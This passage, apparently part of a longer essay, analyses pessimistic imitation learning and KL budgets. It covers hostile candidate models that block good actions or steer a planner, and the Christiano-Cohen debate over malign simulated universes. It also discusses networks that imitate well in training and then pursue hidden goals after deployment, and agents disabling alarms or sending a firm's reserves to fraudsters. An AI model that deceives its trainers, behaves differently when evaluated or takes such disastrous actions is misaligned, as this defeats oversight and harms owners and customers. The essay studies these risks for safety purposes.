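A million bits is 125 kilobytes, which may be too little to describe a person.

The last column is a worst case. In a favourable case, the number of questions grows only in proportion to the length of the true model. A very short wrong model starts about a million bits ahead of a million-bit true one. The demonstrator's choices must supply a million bits of evidence to cancel that lead, and about another million to push the wrong model below α. At one bit per choice, that takes about two million choices. Someone making one choice a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 11 years.

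The paper's remedy is an initial period of demonstrations, which can raise *w* enormously or hardly at all. If models holding half of the remaining weight confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true model's weight doubles each time. It can then rise from 2 to the power −1,000,000 to about one half in a million steps. But if there are a million wrong models with the same weight as the true one, and each makes a single mistake at a different step, 500,000 demonstrations only double the true model's weight, to about one in 500,000.

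A similar problem arises with exceptions that the demonstrations never test. Suppose the firm's owner would refuse to pay strangers in advance, and describing this exception takes 20 bits. However many ordinary invoices the owner pays, the true model keeps a millionth of the weight of a simpler model without the exception. The designers see one model with 99.9999% of the weight and may conclude that they can safely raise α to 0.005. That would drop the true model from the top set, and the agent would pay strangers in advance.

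Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the remedy may fail if most of the models behave almost identically during the demonstrations. To keep the owner's exception with 99% confidence, the threshold α would have to be about 10⁻⁸. If the untested parts of the owner's policy took 1,000 bits to describe, α would have to be about 10⁻³⁰³. Sending the owner one fake invoice from a stranger could therefore help more than sending another million ordinary ones.

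Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general guidance on estimating *w*, which depends entirely on the prior. Even the choice of programming language affects *w*, and they see no clear reason to prefer one language. Designers may not notice if they have set α too high, because the main visible effect is that the agent asks fewer questions.

### Candidates that turn hostile

A list that includes every short program will include some that predict the demonstrator well until a chosen moment and then serve another goal. Like the twins, these candidates can't make a harmful action more likely under the minimum rule as long as the true model is in the top set.

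A hostile candidate can still block good actions. Suppose the true model gives the operator a 0.9 probability of continuing and a 0.1 probability of stopping. A hostile model with equal weight assigns 0.45 to continuing, 0.1 to stopping and 0.45 to disabling the alarm. Adding up the lower of the two probabilities for each action gives 0.55, so the imitator asks for help 45% of the time. Each time the operator continues, the hostile model's odds halve. With α = 0.001, it drops out after the operator has continued ten times, which takes about 11 questions. A hostile model that gave both normal actions zero probability would force a question every time, but the operator's first answer would rule it out.

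Blocking is more dangerous if nobody is available to answer. Suppose the operator carelessly disables the alarm 1% of the time. A hostile model that predicts this action with certainty reduces the minimums for continuing and stopping to zero, leaving 0.01 for disabling the alarm. If the designers have the agent rescale the minimums to sum to 1 when it gets no answer, it will disable the alarm every time. Always disabling the alarm is 4.6 nats from the operator's policy, which is within a 10-nat budget.

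A hostile world-model can steer the planner in a different way. Suppose running a machine at its usual speed is worth 0.6 and running it at half speed is worth 0.3, but the hostile model predicts zero reward at the usual speed and 0.5 at half speed. The worst cases are then 0 and 0.3, so the agent chooses half speed. While it does so, nothing tests the false prediction about the usual speed. But if the agent draws the correct world-model and a mentor-model that uses the usual speed, it has a 15% chance of deferring at that step. If the mentor then runs the machine at the usual speed, the reward refutes the hostile model. The planner's safety theorem still applies.

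### The 2021 debate about hostile models

In the 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one worry was that many deceptive models could push out the true one. Cohen answered that a low enough α prevents this. If a hostile model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, it starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times the true model's weight. The true model's weight is then at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so α must be around 10⁻³² or lower. An α that low can still keep the true model, but it makes the worst-case limit on the number of questions astronomical.

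Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that some hostile models might be short. A predictor that considers every program will consider some that simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could guess that someone is using their universe to make predictions. They could output data that match what the predictor has seen in some important world, and later insert a well-timed mistake that serves their interests. The program would need to specify only the simple laws of their universe, since the beings would work out the rest.

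Cohen published a response in May 2021 and debated it with Christiano in the comments. Cohen and Hutter (2025) restate that response in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. To match the data, the beings must happen to pick our world from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. Cohen and Hutter argue that a program that sampled from that distribution directly, without simulating any beings, would be a simpler explanation. Christiano had also suggested that ordinary explanations are at a disadvantage because they must specify where in the world the data come from. Cohen and Hutter respond that the beings would have to pick out the same place, so both explanations need that information.

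The debate depends on whether a program can define "important and exploitable" more briefly than it can describe a universe whose inhabitants would work it out. Neither side has a way to measure this. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano considers the argument possibly correct, rather than likely, for the systems people will actually build. They also say later conversations didn't make clear whether he accepts their point about location. For the pessimistic imitator, the answer mainly affects how low α must be and how many questions it asks.

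### Whether the demonstrator deserves the trust

Even when the top set contains the true model, the guarantees are only as good as the demonstrator. The designers can check how a demonstrator behaves in familiar conditions, but an advanced agent might have far more power than any person has ever held, and nobody has observed how people behave with that much power.

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans, with no reward to maximise, would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, whereas training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from a person. Cohen and Hutter reply to six counterarguments, including Christiano's. Most describe part of the imitator taking over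 its behaviour.

Another argument, from David Krueger, resembles Theorem 1. He argues that "achieve this goal as well as possible" can be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first rule from cases where people performed well. Cohen and Hutter respond that a model has to explain all the data, and that one in which people act normally in most situations but optimally in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated.

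The twins in Theorem 1 are complicated in this way, but the two positions are compatible, because an imitator with no reward to maximise would rarely follow the twins. For 20-bit twins, the earlier calculation gave a switch in one lifetime in a million. Even that would be worrying for a system with a million copies, because the chance of at least one switch would be about 63%. If the twins took 1,000 extra bits, the risk from their minimum share would be negligible.

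Another argument, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, concerns deception. A part of the network with its own goals might imitate people well during training so that training doesn't change it, and then pursue those goals after deployment. Cohen and Hutter give two replies:

- Making good predictions doesn't require this part to have any concept of a later deployment. As far as its task is concerned, the world can end when the computation does.
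- During training, its only useful job is to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A component that always answered "yes" would do this equally well, so training should gradually replace it with something simpler.

They admit that the second reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and is harder to make if the two parts share parameters. The first reply may be weaker for language models, because their training text includes descriptions of how language models are trained and deployed. In LawZero's safety case, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. But commercial models have usually also gone through reinforcement learning, so such evidence doesn't settle what a pure imitator would do.

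Cohen and Hutter also consider an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligent AI taking over the world. They expect it to write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would work. If the imitator simulates a person making a plan, it has computed the plan but not carried it out. These arguments are less reassuring for an agent whose outputs control bank accounts or computers, because a person can do considerable harm with those without taking over the world.

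On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers of Cohen and Hutter raised two objections to the basic argument. The first reader argued that people have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, so history provides no evidence of what they would do if they could. This reader agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because they are unlikely to become powerful enough, and thought relying on an AI's weakness was a poor long-term strategy. The person who posted the article replied that most people have little desire for ever more power, and that a good imitator would have little desire for it too. The objector doubted this, and would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people were willing to take $10 trillion without broad consent.

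This objection is strong against the claim that imitators wouldn't seize power, but weaker against the claim about extinction, since both people in the exchange expected the vast majority of humans not to want extinction. LawZero's safety case, which Cohen co-authored, makes the related point that a system trained to imitate people may also copy drives such as self-preservation, which could be dangerous when combined with superhuman abilities.

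The second objection was that some people want mass death, including certain religious extremists and radical environmentalists. The reply was that such groups are unlikely to train the most capable models, and that calling for a smaller population is very different from being willing to kill people. This reply may be enough for a pure imitator of the general public, which would behave like a typical person most of the time.

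Having a true model among the candidates isn't enough once a reward maximiser is added. If the demonstrations come from a crowd, the trusted policy is a mixture of all its members' policies. When the members are equally represented, an agent that always behaves like one of them diverges from the mixture by at most the logarithm of the crowd's size. For 10 million people, that is about 16 nats, so an agent with the 20-nat budget that some of the silent teachers had could copy a harmful member. A pessimistic imitator wouldn't prevent this, because the harmful behaviour is part of the policy it imitates. The designers would need to choose demonstrators who all avoid the disaster, or set a budget too small for the agent to copy the worst of them.

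## What caution costs in reward and how to set it

A small KL budget makes it harder for an agent to copy the worst member of a crowd, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on an ordinary member. If rewards are normally distributed, that limit has a simple formula.

### The square-root limit on reward

Suppose the total reward under the base policy is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best policy within a KL budget reweights each outcome by an exponential function of its reward. Doing this to a normal distribution raises its mean but leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means differ by *g*, is *g*²/(2σ²). Setting this equal to a budget of *b* nats gives the largest possible gain in average reward:

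$$g = \sigma\sqrt{2b}$$

A budget of 2 nats therefore raises the average reward by at most 2σ, and doubling that limit to 4σ takes four times the budget, or 8 nats.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same ceiling for any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For any positive number λ, a general property of KL divergence gives

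$$\lambda g \;\le\; b + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{\lambda(r-\bar r)}\right] \;\le\; b + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

where *r̄* is the average reward under the base policy. The second inequality is the condition on the tails. Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives σ√(2*b*) again. A better training algorithm can't beat this ceiling, because it depends only on the rewards that the base policy already earns. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) repeats the limit for true reward and notes that earlier experiments found gains in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

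These numbers are easier to interpret through best-of-*N* sampling, whose divergence from the base policy is at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* nats. By this bound, a budget of 2 nats corresponds to keeping the best of about 19 attempts, which gains 1.8σ on average. A budget of 8 nats corresponds to keeping the best of about 8,100, which gains 3.8σ on average.

The formula applies to reward, and utility usually rises less. If reward and utility are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, a budget of 8 nats raises reward by 4 standard deviations but utility by only 2. Mroueh shows that utility falls further behind if the reward increasingly overestimates it as the agent moves away from the base policy.

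The ceiling of σ√(2*b*) fails for the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied, so it is useful as a check. Designers can estimate σ by running the base policy many times. If the trained agent's average reward rises by more than the ceiling, the agent has probably found a kind of outcome that scores far above anything in those runs, and someone should look at what it is doing.

### What each setting controls

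The budget limits how strongly the agent can favour particular actions. With a budget of 2 nats, it can make an action certain if the base policy takes that action at least 14% of the time. With 8 nats, the base policy only has to take the action about once in every 3,000 times.

The threshold α determines which actions the agent can take and how often the models disagree. In the machine operator example, lowering α to 0.04 ruled out stopping the machine, whatever the budget.

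α and the budget interact because disagreement uses up the budget. An agent that always acts uses at least ln(1/*S*) nats, where *S* is the sum of the imitator's minimum probabilities. With a budget of 2 nats and *S* = 0.5, it has 1.3 nats left, enough for a gain of 1.6σ over the rescaled minimums, where σ is now the spread of rewards under those minimums. With *S* = 0.2 the gain falls to 0.9σ, and with *S* = 0.1 the agent can't always act. A very small α and a small budget can therefore produce an agent that does little except ask for help.

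It makes sense for the designers to choose α first, based on how much risk of losing the true model they will accept. They can then measure the disagreement in a trial run and set the budget. A larger budget can make up for disagreement without making forbidden actions possible, though it lets the agent make rare mistakes more often.

### Choosing a budget for a purchasing agent

Suppose an agent buys a firm's supplies for a year, and its reward is the money it saves. When the firm's trusted buyer does the job, annual savings have a standard deviation of £100,000. The owner's main fear is that the agent will send the firm's £10 million reserves to a fraudster, a loss that the reward doesn't count. The chance of the buyer doing this in any given year is one in a billion.

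The table sets the square-root limit on savings beside the earlier limit on rare disasters.

| KL budget for the year | Largest average gain | Highest chance of the disaster | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | £14,000 | 0.08% | £8,000 |
| 0.04 nats | £28,000 | 0.29% | £29,000 |
| 0.5 nats | £100,000 | 3.1% | £308,000 |
| 2 nats | £200,000 | 11% | £1.1 million |
| 8 nats | £400,000 | 42% | £4.2 million |

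The possible gain grows with the square root of the budget, while the possible loss grows almost in proportion to it, so in this comparison the gain exceeds the loss only when the budget is below about 0.04 nats. The difference is largest at about 0.01 nats, but with that budget the agent behaves almost exactly like the buyer, so there is little point in optimising it.

This comparison is pessimistic, because the agent can't use the same nats both to save money and to lose the reserves, and it has no reason to cause the disaster unless doing so earns reward. If the disaster were the top billionth of a normal distribution of scores, the best policy with 8 nats would cause it in 2.3% of years, and the best policy with 2 nats in 0.003%. But a fraudster who offers an impossibly large discount could produce a score far above that range, and the owner can't rule this out in advance.

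The answer is different if the buyer would *never* send the money, because an agent whose base policy is a pessimistic imitator then can't send it either, whatever its budget, as long as the true model stays in the top set. If the owner accepts a 0.1% chance of losing the true model and assumes that the firm would then lose everything, the expected loss is £10,000. With a budget of 2 nats, of which disagreement uses 0.5, the agent can save up to £173,000 more than the buyer. If it asks 2,000 questions and each costs £20 in staff time, up to £123,000 remains after subtracting the cost of the questions and the expected loss.

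Whether the trusted probability is exactly zero matters more than whether the budget is 1 nat or 2. Nobody could tell zero from one in a billion by watching a buyer at work, so the owner would need some other reason to believe the probability is zero, such as a bank mandate that bars the buyer from moving the reserves.

### Tasks that the trusted person could not do

The rule is least useful when nobody knows how to do the task. A doctor can't demonstrate a cure that doesn't exist, and it may require a step no doctor would take. If so, the pessimistic imitator gives that step a probability of zero. Asking the mentor doesn't help either, because the mentor doesn't know the answer.

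People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, the reader who gave the malaria example also mentioned winning a chess game, and thought AI could achieve many ordinary goals in unusual ways. If designers' judgements of outcomes generalise further than their judgements of behaviour, a limit on behaviour ignores the better guide.

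Playing chess well can require a large divergence from a weaker player. Suppose a club player finds the best move a third of the time. An agent that plays the best move 40 times in a row diverges from that player by 40 × ln 3, or about 44 nats. A limit of 8 nats would allow only seven such moves.

The argument is weaker when the designers can't see everything they care about from the outcome. The final position and the record of moves contain nearly all that matters about a chess game, but the designers can't tell from a patient's recovery whether the agent tested the drug on people without their consent. The reason for limiting the agent's behaviour was that it might get a good result in a bad way.

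### Copying actions without the skill behind them

Paul Christiano raised a different problem in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person who is training a robot to stack blocks can stack them in about three seconds 95% of the time, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures, it therefore imitates the person best by failing every time.

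The same thing happens under a KL limit. Always failing has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, from the person's policy, while stacking the blocks slowly has an infinite divergence because the person never does it. A robot with a 10-nat budget can therefore fail or decline to act, but it can't stack the blocks slowly, which is what everyone wants.

Christiano considers this a fundamental problem with imitation and sees no easy, principled fix. Having the person operate the robot by remote control is a partial remedy. The demonstrations would then include slow successes, because the person would be using the same slow arm. This helps only if the designers know where the person's abilities differ from the robot's.

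Such differences are harder to spot in written work. An accountant who writes "I have checked the ledger and the total is correct" has usually checked it. A language model can write the same sentence without opening the ledger, and its divergence from the accountant's writing may be close to zero. If the demonstrations record opening the ledger as a separate action, a base policy can learn to predict that action first, and skipping it will count as a divergence.

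Christiano also suggests imitating a person who has help from another AI. This would extend the trusted policy to tasks the person couldn't do alone, but the designers would then have to trust the helper too. Christiano considers it a sensible fallback to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well the agent's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, but that brings back the danger of an imperfect reward.

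### How ordinary steps can exceed human performance

A small improvement at every step can produce a result that the trusted person would almost never achieve. Suppose a project has 100 steps that contribute independently to its success. A budget of 8 nats, spread evenly, allows 0.08 nats per step, enough to improve each step by 0.4 standard deviations. No single step looks unusual, but the gains add up while the random variation partly cancels, so the project's total improves by 4 of the total's own standard deviations. The trusted person would match the agent's average project only about once in 31,600 attempts.

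How good that result is depends on the person's skill. A beginner playing their best chess game out of 31,600 would still lose to a grandmaster. The budget also has to cover everything the agent does, so if the same 8 nats must last for 100 such projects, the average gain per project falls from 4 standard deviations to 0.4.

Cohen and colleagues claim to have a roadmap only to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", not to "A+ performance". The calculation supports that claim for tasks in which a skilled person's results vary widely and good results come from many small choices. It does not support the claim for tasks that depend on one step the person would never take.

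### A result that no mathematician had reached

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a carefully spaced grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

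The proof used existing tools. Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. According to OpenAI, specialists in algebraic number theory knew the necessary ideas well but were surprised that they were useful in plane geometry.

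Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that no human had tried this approach and most experts had believed the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thought the experts who examined the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said AI systems can pursue unpromising routes for longer without getting overwhelmed.

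This is good evidence that a series of steps, each of which a person might take, can lead to a result no person has reached. Such persistence need not use much of a KL budget. Someone who has a 1% chance of giving up at each step will complete 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts, so an agent that never gives up diverges from that person by only 10 nats over those steps. If the person would also choose the unusual approach only once in a thousand attempts, always choosing it adds 6.9 nats.

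A total of 17 nats is still a large budget for an agent that can do harm, since it would allow a one-in-a-billion disaster in up to 84% of projects. These figures are illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's divergence from any human's policy. The company also tested the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so this success doesn't show how often the approach works.

People could follow the argument once they had seen it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026) gives a simpler and somewhat more general version, and Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

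The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 fits the objection better. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with the company's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of machine-checked code that no human has read through. Even if a mathematician would have written each line with a probability of 99.9%, the whole proof would be 17,000 nats from that mathematician's policy. Any budget small enough to guard against rare disasters would have prevented it. But a computer can check every line, so nobody needs to trust the process that produced them. In mathematics the rule can therefore greatly reduce reward while adding little protection, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a plan for running a hospital, which a computer can't check in this way.

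### Who would accept the cost

The rule makes most sense where a disaster would do far more harm than better performance could do good, and where competent people already avoid that disaster. Examples include transferring large sums, controlling a power station and prescribing drugs. An organisation in one of these fields may be satisfied with an agent that performs as well as its best employees at their best.

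The organisation that sets the budget may not bear the whole loss, however. Suppose that in the purchasing example, £9 million of the £10 million belonged to customers who could not recover it. If the firm counted only its own £1 million, its margin would be widest at a budget of about 1.7 nats instead of 0.01. At that budget it could gain £184,000, but the chance of disaster could be nearly 10% and the expected loss up to £970,000, most of it borne by the customers. Making the firm liable for the full amount would remove its reason to prefer the larger budget.

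Competition between developers adds to this pressure. OpenAI presents the unit distance proof as a step towards automated research in fields such as biology, medicine and AI. A developer that limited its agents would risk losing such results to rivals that didn't. Caution is also hard to advertise, because customers can compare how well two agents perform but can't see a KL budget or α. Many developers already train without a KL penalty because they get better results that way. The pessimistic version would also require them to run several models and pay people to answer questions.

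The cost of those people depends on how often the agent asks. In the travel agency simulation, the imitator asked a question on about 4% of requests. At that rate, a service handling a million decisions a day would generate 40,000 questions. If each took five minutes to answer, the service would need more than 400 people working eight-hour days. If the rate fell to 0.01%, one person could answer them all. A company would need a trial with its own tasks to find out how often its agent would ask.

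Users can sometimes act as the mentor themselves. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the safety and helpfulness of tool-using language-model agents trained in many different ways. The two scores were strongly negatively correlated, with an R² of 0.77, and even training for both at once only moved the agents to a different point on the same line. Yet some of the models that supplied the training examples scored highly on both. Agents that gathered information, gave the user clear options and took no direct action usually earned a perfect safety score and a high helpfulness score. An agent could do the same when its imitators disagree, provided that the user understands the options well enough to be a trustworthy mentor.
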